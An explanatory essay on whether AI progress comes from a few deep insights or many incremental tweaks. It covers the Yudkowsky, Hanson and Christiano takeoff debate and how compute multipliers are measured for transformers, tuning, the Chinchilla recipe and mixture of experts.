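# How to Tell a Deep Insight from an Incremental Tweak in AI Research

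## What the question asks and why people disagree about the answer

AI systems get better for two broad reasons: developers use more computation to train them, and developers find better ways to build and train them. An innovation is any change in how developers build or train a model, other than using more computation. A few innovations are famous, but most are small adjustments to a training recipe that only a specialist would notice.

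Since at least 2008, people who forecast AI have argued over whether its progress comes mainly from a few deep insights or from many incremental tweaks. They call progress lumpy if a few large steps account for most of it, and smooth if it comes from many small ones. The answer bears on how suddenly AI might advance and whether one laboratory could pull far ahead of the rest. It depends on what "deep" means, which the people arguing have seldom defined.

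### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, has it predict each next token (roughly a word or part of one), and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

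Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token, measured over a large body of text. The error for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Loss never reaches zero on real writing, because nobody could predict every word of it.

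Loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. Researchers fit the pattern with a scaling law, in which the loss falls as a power of compute:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the floor on the loss that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α are constants fitted to the results of training runs. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Doubling the compute cuts it by a little over 3%.

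The same innovation can look trivial or important depending on whether you measure the improvement in loss or the compute saved. If a change to the training method halves the compute needed to reach any given loss, it lowers the reducible loss by about 3% at a fixed compute budget, which looks like a tweak. But it also halves the bill for training a model to the same loss.

### Two architectures

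Two designs, or architectures, recur in arguments about what counts as a deep insight. The older is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, learned gates control how much of the old memory is kept and how much new content is added. Anything in the first sentence that matters for the last one has to survive every update in between. The LSTM also cannot begin the calculation for the 500th token until it has finished the 499th, which wastes much of the power of chips built to do thousands of calculations in parallel.

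The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, drops the step-by-step memory. For each position in the text, it computes a score against each of the other positions, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. This operation is called attention. When the task is to predict the next token, each position can use only earlier ones. During training, the comparisons for all positions happen at once, as large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do well. A word can also draw directly on another word a thousand places back. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. How much compute the transformer saves over the LSTM varies with the scale of the training run.

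### The dispute

The best-known version of the argument began as an exchange of blog posts in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues published it as a book in 2013. The two men debated whether a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it far surpassed everything else. Yudkowsky thought this likely. He put the jump on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades, according to his own summary in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions.

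In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes an insight as a piece of abstract knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His standard example is Newton's calculus. He contrasts insight with an imaginary species that evolves the ability to add 5, later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on, until it can handle the cases it meets and no longer needs general addition. Someone who understands addition can handle all of those cases at once. He concludes that AI programmers with insights into intelligence might gain discontinuous advantages over programmers without them.

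Yudkowsky described other sources of sudden change besides insight. One is the cascade, where one development opens the way to the next, as farming led to debt records and so to writing. Another is the cycle, where a process feeds its own output back in. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each fission set off an average of k further fissions. At k = 0.9994 the reaction dies away, but at k = 1.0006, the value the physicists reached, it grows without levelling off, so a small change in k has a large effect. Yudkowsky could therefore lose the argument about deep insights and still hold that AI will advance suddenly.

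Hanson also expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it to be spread across the world, with many systems at similar levels of ability. A decade after the original debate, he wrote that the main reason he could see to expect one system to leap ahead was that AI progress might be unusually lumpy, arriving in fewer and larger packages than innovation usually does. A team that found one very large package might then jump far past its rivals. He thinks the evidence is against AI progress being that lumpy. Research on innovation in general finds that most of the value lies in many small innovations, and he sees the same pattern so far in computer science and AI. He grants that there are exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, and he proposed testing his view by checking whether citations are more concentrated in machine learning than in other fields.

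The nuclear case weakens his argument more than a mere exception would, because the first bomb also took many small improvements. Each alone added nothing to the explosive yield, but together they took it from zero to about 20 kilotons. A result can therefore arrive suddenly even when the steps toward it were small and numerous.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since become the main defender of gradual change. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a good deal. He also wrote that past AI applications had "a relatively small loading on key-insights". When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the matter in a long online conversation, Yudkowsky responded to that line by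 asking whether transformers, as the key to text prediction, were a counterexample.

Christiano accepts that a single idea can rescue a project. Yudkowsky gave him the example of a system that fails until somebody tells its builders about batch normalization, a technique that stabilises training. Christiano replied that this will happen all the time to individual projects, but not at the state of the art, because the leading projects have already made the easy improvements. He expects giant wins that nobody has yet taken to be rare in fields where many well-funded teams compete, but he expects jumps in fields that have received little money. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

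Yudkowsky objected that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights may have far less than 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

### Why the classification matters

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Alexander, 2022) explains why the answer matters. If AI advances gradually, people will see a transformation coming. They can learn from testing systems somewhat below human level, and governments will have time to react. But control will be divided among many companies and states, with the usual muddle. If AI advances suddenly, there will be little warning, and any safety method will have to be ready before anyone can try it on the systems it is meant for. Whoever builds the first such system could have complete control over what follows. People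 who expect gradual progress should therefore put more effort into steering governments and companies, while those who expect sudden progress should put more into getting the technical work right in advance.

Whether progress comes from deep insights or incremental tweaks affects how easily rivals can catch up. A laboratory that alone has a deep insight may hold a lead that its rivals cannot close by spending more. If progress is the sum of several hundred tweaks, the rivals probably have most of them already and can find substitutes for others.

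However, even perfectly smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's view with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The jump from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the jump from 66 to 200 transforms society.

### The same events, read differently

Later events have not settled the disagreement, because each side interprets them as support for its own view. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero surpassed it the following year without learning from any human games. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence against Hanson, since it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change your estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, though two large ones in a row would count for more. Christiano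 attributed the jump to money, arguing that individual programmers had written most earlier Go programs and that you should expect a jump when a large laboratory takes over.

AlphaGo does not clearly count as a deep insight. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said that it contained very little innovation relative to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. He was using it to show that small technical steps can have large results. People could classify AlphaGo as either a deep insight or an incremental tweak, depending on whether they judge it by its new ideas or its playing strength.

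People disagree in a similar way about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023) that its advantage over GPT-3 came from many small improvements rather than a few big ones. That seems to fit Hanson's view. The other side replies that the transformer was one very simple idea, and that most of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3 comes from far more compute, plus the engineering needed to spread the training over more chips. On this view, the hacks in a new system are a poor guide to what it needed. The first system to reach some level of ability tends to be full of hacks because its builders don't yet understand which parts matter, and later versions remove them.

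OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's design, so outsiders cannot count the insights behind it. But the two readings may not conflict, because Altman was describing the work that went into getting from one model to the next, while his critics are describing the shortest recipe that would reproduce the result. They expect that recipe to need at most two insights beyond those in GPT-3's recipe.

### Four measures and what each is for

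Yudkowsky noticed in 2008 that discoveries all differ from one another and are hard to measure on a common scale. Thirteen years later, Christiano asked whether one could measure how fast AI researchers improve their systems. Yudkowsky was still unconvinced and asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the compute needed for a task falls, since for almost any task the first system to manage it needs a lot of compute and later systems need less. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be interesting to know but doubted that it was relevant to anything important.

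Whether it is relevant depends on the decision at hand. There are four quantities that people may have in mind when they call an innovation deep, and each suits a different purpose:

- The compute multiplier is the factor by which an innovation cuts the training compute needed for the same performance, and it serves forecasting, because a forecaster can combine it with expected growth in compute itself.
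- Counterfactual delay is how much later others would have found the idea if its discoverers had not, and it helps in estimating how long a lead one laboratory could hold by keeping the idea to itself.
- Conceptual novelty is how far the idea departs from what the field already knew, whatever its effect, and it matters most for giving credit.
- Downstream capability is what the trained system can do on tasks people care about, as opposed to its loss, and it is the quantity to look at when judging an innovation's effects on the world.

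## Measuring the compute multiplier at one scale

To measure an innovation's compute multiplier, researchers have to train models with and without it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the multiplier as a function of the compute that the older method uses, because some innovations save more at larger scales. A measurement at one scale gives one point on that function.

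### The procedure

1. Choose the reference algorithm, meaning the older method you are comparing against, and keep the rest of the training recipe the same.
2. Choose a dataset and a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and set some of the text aside for testing.
3. Choose a target loss on the test text that both methods can reach.
4. Tune both methods with equal effort.
5. Train a model with each method until it reaches the target, count the FLOP, and divide the reference algorithm's total by the new method's.

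Suppose a model with 100 million parameters reaches the target after 2 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A model of the same size with a new kind of layer needs only 1.5 billion tokens, but the layer adds 5% to the arithmetic for each token, so the total is 9.45 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The multiplier is 1.27. Counting only tokens would give 1.33.

Few runs end exactly at the target loss, so researchers have to work out when each run reached it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained a baseline model for 50,000 steps, where a step is one update of the parameters, and used its final loss as the target. They then found the first step at which each modified model reached that loss. A model that reached it at step 25,000 would have a multiplier of 2. If a modified model never reached it, they used that model's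 best loss as the target instead and found the step at which the baseline had reached it.

This needs only one run per method, but it can mislead. Most training recipes gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the loss falls quickly as the rate drops. A run that reaches the target loss halfway through a long schedule has not yet had that benefit, so its loss at that point is higher than that of a run planned to end there. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* that the ranking of two methods can reverse as the learning rate falls, so they compare only finished runs.

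Their alternative is to train the reference algorithm on several amounts of data, fit a curve through the final losses, and read off how much data it would have needed to match the new method. To take invented numbers, suppose the fitted curve is

L(D) = 2.0 + 1.5 · D^(−0.3)

where D is billions of tokens. The new method finishes a run of 10 billion tokens at a loss of 2.68. Setting L(D) to 2.68 gives D = (1.5/0.68)^(1/0.3), or about 14. The reference algorithm needs 14 billion tokens to do what the new method does with 10 billion, so the multiplier is 1.4 if each token costs the same.

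These two ways of reading the crossing point can give very different multipliers. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with a version that had several older parts put back in. They got a multiplier of 1.33 from fitted curves, and they note that individual training curves would have given 2.7.

### Why a ratio of compute is easier to compare than a difference in loss

On the same 10 billion tokens, the reference algorithm in the example would have reached a loss of 2.75, so the new method lowered the loss by 0.07. That number is hard to interpret because losses depend on the text and the tokenizer, so a drop of 0.07 on news articles isn't comparable to the same drop on computer code. The same drop also takes a larger increase in data as the loss approaches its floor. On the curve above, going from 2.75 to 2.68 takes 1.4 times the data, but going from 2.25 to 2.18 takes three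 times the data.

A ratio of compute avoids both problems, and people can convert it into a dollar value. The blog post *Compute Multipliers* gives the example of a company with 4,000 graphics chips at $25,000 each, for which a 5% gain in efficiency is worth about $5 million. The gain is worth slightly more than adding 5% more chips, because chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for one another, so a cluster that is 20% larger might be only 18% faster.

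The post also argues that a record test score is not by itself evidence of a good idea, because almost any architecture will set a record with enough compute. Judging the idea requires comparing it with alternatives at equal compute.

The ratio works less well for changes to the data or the tokenizer, because these change the measure of performance as well as the performance itself. Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for both from other people's work instead of running their own experiments. They judged both estimates, about 1.7× for tokenizers and up to 3× for datasets, to be highly uncertain.

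### Amodei's size classes

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei sorted compute multipliers into three sizes. He wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2×, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2×, and occasionally finds very large ones of about 10×. In his example, a 2× multiplier would let a company score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He added that companies spend the savings on training better models.

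Multipliers generally don't combine perfectly, but if they did, about 13 small ones would equal one very large one, since 1.2¹³ is about 10.7. So any count of how much progress came from big steps depends heavily on the boundaries between the classes.

Amodei classifies innovations only by how much compute they save, so a bug fix can belong in the same class as an innovation that took ten years of theory. He did not list which innovations belong in each class. He is well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check his claims because AI companies guard their multipliers as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore need published experiments to place real innovations in his classes.

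### What single components are worth

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a very small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They started from a modern recipe, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Older choice | Newer choice | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Other common learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05 |
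| GeLU activation | SwiGLU activation | 1.17 |
| Sinusoidal positions | Rotary positions | 1.44 |
| SGD optimiser | AdamW optimiser | 1.67 |
| Normalisation after each block | Normalisation before each block | 1.87 |

An activation function is a curve that the network applies to numbers inside a layer. Without it, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than one. SwiGLU replaces the single curve with the product of two calculations, so one can scale the other up or down. Transformers need position encodings because attention by itself ignores word order. Sinusoidal encodings add a fixed pattern of waves to each token's list of numbers. Rotary encodings rotate the lists by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are.

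An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the parameters. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) applies one learning rate to every parameter, while AdamW adjusts each parameter's step size according to its recent history. Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network so that they don't grow too large or shrink towards zero. The original transformer did this after each block of calculations, and modern ones do it before.

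All of these fall below 2×, and the largest comes from moving an existing operation from one side of a block to the other. Someone ranking the list by originality would probably put rotary positions near the top and that change near the bottom.

The experiment used a small model and an undemanding loss target. GPT-3 was nearly 50,000 times larger than this model. At the target loss of 5.3, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 200. Gundlach and colleagues chose this target because it was the lowest loss that all of the ablated models could reach.

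Sanderson and colleagues used larger models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They classified rotary positions, layer normalisation and FlashAttention (a faster way of computing attention) as innovations that help at every scale. Together, these gave a multiplier of about 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger one. Even the higher figure, for three innovations combined, is well below Amodei's top class.

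Rotary positions are the best case for comparing estimates, because several people have measured them. Gundlach and colleagues got a multiplier of 1.44, and they cite an earlier replication that found savings of only 10% to 30%. Sanderson and colleagues got 1.87 in their smaller model and 1.35 in their larger one. They also roughly estimated 1.7 by comparing the parameter counts of two published models with similar scores. So rotary positions count as a small innovation by some of these estimates and a medium one by others.

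Some of this spread is probably error. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, layer normalisation has a higher multiplier than rotary positions, even though it lowered the best loss by only 0.044 and rotary positions lowered it by 0.144. They also report a multiplier of 0.964 for sparse attention, which computes attention over only some of the earlier tokens. But the model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, so it must have passed the target before the end of the run. By their definition, its multiplier should be at least 1. Differences of a few tenths between published multipliers therefore deserve little weight.

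### Unequal tuning

The most serious error in these measurements comes from step 4. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and the amount of text per update, and their best values differ between methods. People who have spent months on a new method have usually found good settings for it, but they may run the older method with settings copied from someone else's paper. If so, part of the improvement they measure comes from their tuning rather than the new method.

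In the years just before the transformer became dominant, researchers published several language model designs that appeared to beat the LSTM, including the recurrent highway network and a design found by an automated search through thousands of candidates. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned the LSTM and both of these designs with the same automatic hyperparameter tuner, which ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

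The results are in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 60 equally likely words. On a standard collection of news text, the highway network had a published perplexity of 65.4, the machine-designed network had 64.0, and an LSTM of about the same size had 69.0. After tuning, the LSTM scored 58.3, the machine-designed network 59.7 and the highway network 62.2.

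Melis and colleagues retrained their best models from different random starting points to see how much luck was involved, and decided that only gaps of about 1.0 or more were reliable. The LSTM's lead over the machine-designed network was therefore small but probably real. The LSTM had gained far more from the search than the others, and they suspected this was because the inventors of the highway network had already tuned their design carefully. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, independently got an ordinary LSTM down to 57.3.

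These comparisons held the number of parameters equal, not the compute, so we can't calculate compute multipliers from them. But anyone counting innovations in early 2017 would have included at least two whose gains disappeared once someone tuned the LSTM properly.

Poorly tuned baselines are still a problem. Wen and colleagues looked at optimisers whose inventors had mostly claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW. Many of the inventors had taken the settings for their AdamW baseline from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, a gain at least as large as the typical claimed speed-up.

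They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals in the same way. For each optimiser, they varied one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others fixed, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change met that threshold. After tuning, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. One of the earlier claims closest to this result was 1.4× for an optimiser called Soap, whose inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately.

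Giving both methods identical settings is also unfair. AdamW works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimiser, needs about 0.6, so running both at 0.1 puts Lion at a disadvantage.

This makes two large retests of changes to the transformer harder to interpret, because both kept the settings fixed. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published modifications in one codebase and tested them on a model with 223 million parameters. Most did not help, but SwiGLU and RMSNorm, a simplified form of normalisation, did. The other successes were mostly minor changes, changes that made the model bigger or slower, or ideas that their inventors had developed in the same codebase. Implementation errors are unlikely to explain all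 the failures, since Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer modifications on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They scored the models by average accuracy on 12 tests instead of by loss. To measure chance variation, they trained the baseline three times from different random seeds, and concluded that a gain of less than about half a percentage point could be luck. Even if all 19 modifications were useless, the usual 5% threshold would leave a 62% chance that at least one would appear to work. Only two showed a gain that held up after correcting for the number of modifications tested.

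Both teams used settings that suited the standard transformer, so a modification could have failed because it needed different settings. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the problem they were trying to remove. They also point out that Narang and colleagues tried 25 variations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer, and 23 still fell short. That check is reasonable, but it covers only one design. The retests are good evidence that most published modifications don't work when added to a standard recipe without retuning, and weaker evidence that they would never work.

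Tuning also affects how much to trust the table of ablations above. Gundlach and colleagues normally tried three learning rates for each version, and tried others if the best was not the default. This is better than copying the settings, but it is still a coarse search. They acknowledge that better hyperparameters could narrow the gaps they measured, and give the example of SGD, which researchers long thought was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers. More recent work found only a small difference with the right settings. The learning rate correction by Wen and colleagues had a larger effect than any single change in the table.

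### Gains that do not show in FLOP

Even a perfect measurement of FLOP would miss some of the most useful innovations. FlashAttention is the clearest example. Chips can do arithmetic much faster than they can move numbers in and out of main memory, so during ordinary attention they spend much of their time waiting for data. FlashAttention does the calculation in chunks that fit in a small, fast memory on the chip. The arithmetic is essentially the same, and Sanderson and colleagues measured a compute multiplier of 1.06 in the smaller of their two models and 1.00 in the larger. But training time fell from 106 minutes to 83 in the smaller model and from 484 to 320 in the larger, making training 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

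FlashAttention shows no improvement when compute is measured in FLOP, but it would count under Amodei's definition, which includes ways of running a model more efficiently on the same hardware. Measuring in FLOP also leaves out part of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because processing every position at once saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

Other innovations make a model faster to run after training. In multi-query attention, parts of the attention mechanism share one set of stored numbers instead of keeping separate sets, so the model fetches less from memory for each token it generates. Sanderson and colleagues cite the original tests, in which training took about as long as before but the time to generate each token fell from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The training multiplier was therefore about 1, although generation became about twelve times faster.

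Training can also fail completely when the numbers inside a network grow out of control partway through a run, wasting all the compute used up to that point. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training noticeably more reliable. The multiplier cannot reflect this benefit because it is calculated only from runs that reached the target. HybridNorm, one of the two successful modifications in Zhao and colleagues' retest, looked like a clear improvement at 1.2 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters with the same settings, training broke down on all three attempts, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500.

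Finally, a test on short texts cannot show how well an innovation works on long ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, about a paragraph each. They expect the gain from rotary positions to depend on sequence length, so their figure of 1.44 may not hold for models that process whole books. FlashAttention also made it practical to train on sequences about four times as long as before, a benefit that a multiplier measured on single paragraphs cannot include.

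## Repeating the measurement at other scales

An innovation's size class can depend on how large the training run is, so researchers repeat the measurement at several levels of training compute and compare the multipliers. An innovation is scale-dependent if its multiplier grows or shrinks as compute increases, and scale-independent if it stays about the same.

### The multiplier as a function of compute

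Gundlach and colleagues define f(C) so that the new method, using compute C/f(C), reaches the same performance as the reference algorithm using compute C. If f(10¹⁸) is 5, the new method needs only 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the reference algorithm at 10¹⁸ FLOP. C is always the reference algorithm's compute, not the new method's.

Scaling laws show when f will change with C. Suppose the loss above the floor is A · C^(−a) for the older method and B · C^(−b) for the new one. The floor is the same for both, because it depends on the text and not on the model. Setting the two losses equal gives

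f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the exponents a and b are equal, C drops out and the multiplier is the same at every scale. The two methods are then parallel lines on logarithmic axes. If the new method has the larger exponent, the lines spread apart and the multiplier keeps growing with scale as long as both scaling laws hold. A measurement at one scale gives the distance between the lines but not their slopes, so it can't show whether an innovation is scale-dependent.

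### From the LSTM to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They used the same web text and tokenizer for both, and made the models larger by widening them in steps. To set the learning rates, they tried eight values in short runs at each of 11 widths, then fitted a line through the best ones. They took the lowest loss that each kind of model reached at each amount of compute from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted these curves:

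Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Putting these numbers into the formula for f gives roughly C^0.28 / 4,200. The multiplier is about 7 for an LSTM budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 365 for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget nearly doubles the multiplier.

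These multipliers are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded curves give 6.8, while Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9. At a loss of 4.4, the figures are about 25 and 29, respectively.

The same method gives a very different result for a bundle of tweaks. Gundlach and colleagues also trained their older-style transformer, which has several older parts put back in, at a range of sizes. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version and 0.067 for the LSTM. They treat the small difference between the two transformers as negligible, but it adds up over a long enough extrapolation. From 10¹⁵ FLOP to 1.3 × 10²², a gap of 0.004 would raise the multiplier they measured for the whole bundle from 1.33× to nearly 3×.

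Sanderson and colleagues estimated the gain from larger runs, using compute figures in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and tested it on translation. The smaller transformer trained on 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and beat a rival that had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a multiplier of at least 23. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and did about as well as a group of convolutional networks that had used 1.2 × 10²¹, a multiplier of about 52. The multiplier is higher at the larger budget, as the fitted curves predict, but the curves give about 87 and 187 at those two budgets, almost four times as much in both cases. This is a rough check, because the rivals were not plain LSTMs and the task was different, but it suggests that the true gain in 2017 was in the tens.

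A statistical approach gave a lower number. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted one model of loss to 103 transformers and 127 other language models, then compared its predictions for a transformer and a non-transformer with the same number of parameters and amount of data. They estimated the transformer's advantage at about 7×, but warned that this could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute effectively. Gundlach and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of 60×, and they estimate 77× at 2017 budgets.

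### Whose budget?

The 365× above applies when the LSTM has a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If the transformer has that budget instead, the same two curves give a multiplier of about 3,600.

| Budget in FLOP | Multiplier if the LSTM has this budget | Multiplier if the transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 7 | 15 |
| 10¹⁹ | 49 | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 365 | 3,600 |

The last row shows why the columns differ. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of about 3.2. A transformer could reach the same loss with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 365 times less. But a transformer trained with the full 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would reach a loss of about 2.7, and an LSTM would need about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3,600 times more, to match it. The second multiplier is larger because that comparison is at a much lower loss, where the curves are further apart. If the multiplier were the same at every scale,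 both comparisons would give the same number.

Fixing the older method's compute as the anchor shows how much less compute the innovation needs to match a model that you could have built anyway. If you fix the new method's compute instead, you get the amount needed to match today's models without the innovation. Forecasters who work with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers of the innovations in use, need the second anchor because they start from the compute that developers actually use. But the 3,600× figure describes a hypothetical, since nobody would have trained an LSTM with 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023.

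Papers often report a multiplier without stating its reference scale. For an innovation as scale-dependent as the transformer, the choice of scale alone can change the multiplier by a factor of ten.

### How much data to use for each parameter

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between training a large model on less text and training a smaller one on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Their recipe is called Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used small models and didn't count the parameters in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

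Switching to Chinchilla's recipe changes only a ratio. Nobody needs a new architecture or a new optimiser. Gundlach and colleagues work out its multiplier without training any models, by assuming that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the model size and amount of data that Kaplan's recipe recommends for a budget C. These are N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ · C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ · C^0.27.
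2. Put them into the scaling law to get the loss.
3. Work out how much compute Chinchilla's recipe needs to reach that loss, which is about 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5, and divide C by it.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's recipe calls for about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, and the loss is 2.22. Chinchilla's recipe reaches the same loss with about 3 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, using 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the compute multiplier is 3.7.

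The measured value is about 1.5 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, falls to almost exactly 1 near 10¹⁹, then rises to 1.2 at 10²⁰ and about 11 at 3 × 10²³, which was GPT-3's budget. It dips because the two recipes cross. Kaplan's formula makes the model somewhat too small for very small budgets and far too big for large ones, and it happens to be nearly right between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP.

Someone who tested this correction at 10²⁰ FLOP would have classed it as a small tweak, but at GPT-3's budget the same idea would belong with Amodei's very large multipliers.

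However, the calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's recipe. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody outside the company knows which recipe was used. GPT-3 is a useful check because OpenAI published its size. Kaplan's formula would have given it about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI actually used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, much closer to Chinchilla's recipe. On the same scaling law, switching the real GPT-3 to Chinchilla's recipe would have reduced its compute by a factor of about 3, not 11. The calculation therefore overstates the saving for GPT-3, and other developers may also have departed from Kaplan's recipe.

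Gundlach and colleagues report that moving from the LSTM to a transformer trained on Kaplan's recipe was worth 352× at 2023 budgets, which is close to the 365× calculated earlier only by coincidence. Their number is for the older-style transformer and appears to use the transformer's budget. The fitted curve for that model gives about 1,400× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and dividing by 3.7 to undo the Chinchilla correction leaves about 380×, close to what they report.

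### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token.

Gundlach and colleagues give mixture of experts a constant multiplier of 2, based on several earlier comparisons, most of which found a gain of about 2× or less. They did not test it themselves because mixture-of-experts models are hard to train well at small scales.

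*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, disputes this. It argues that mixture of experts is strongly scale-dependent and probably worth more than 2×, relying on two studies that put the gain at 7× and 20×.

The 7× figure comes from Tian, Chen and colleagues' *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They trained over 300 models at Ant Group, mostly to learn how the gain depends on the fraction of experts in use, the size of each expert and the compute budget. They tuned the learning rate and the amount of text per update separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models at different budgets. The gain grew with compute in every design they tested. For a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time, their formula predicted a multiplier of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP.

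They then tested the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens: a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion. The final losses differed by about 0.01. Because both models were trained on the same amount of text, the ratio of their compute is about the ratio of their parameters in use, a little over 7. This is a good test because it used more than ten times the compute of the runs behind the formula. Its one weakness is that both models were trained on far more text than a developer would choose to reach that loss with the least compute. Either kind of model could have reached it with less compute if its size and data had been better balanced.

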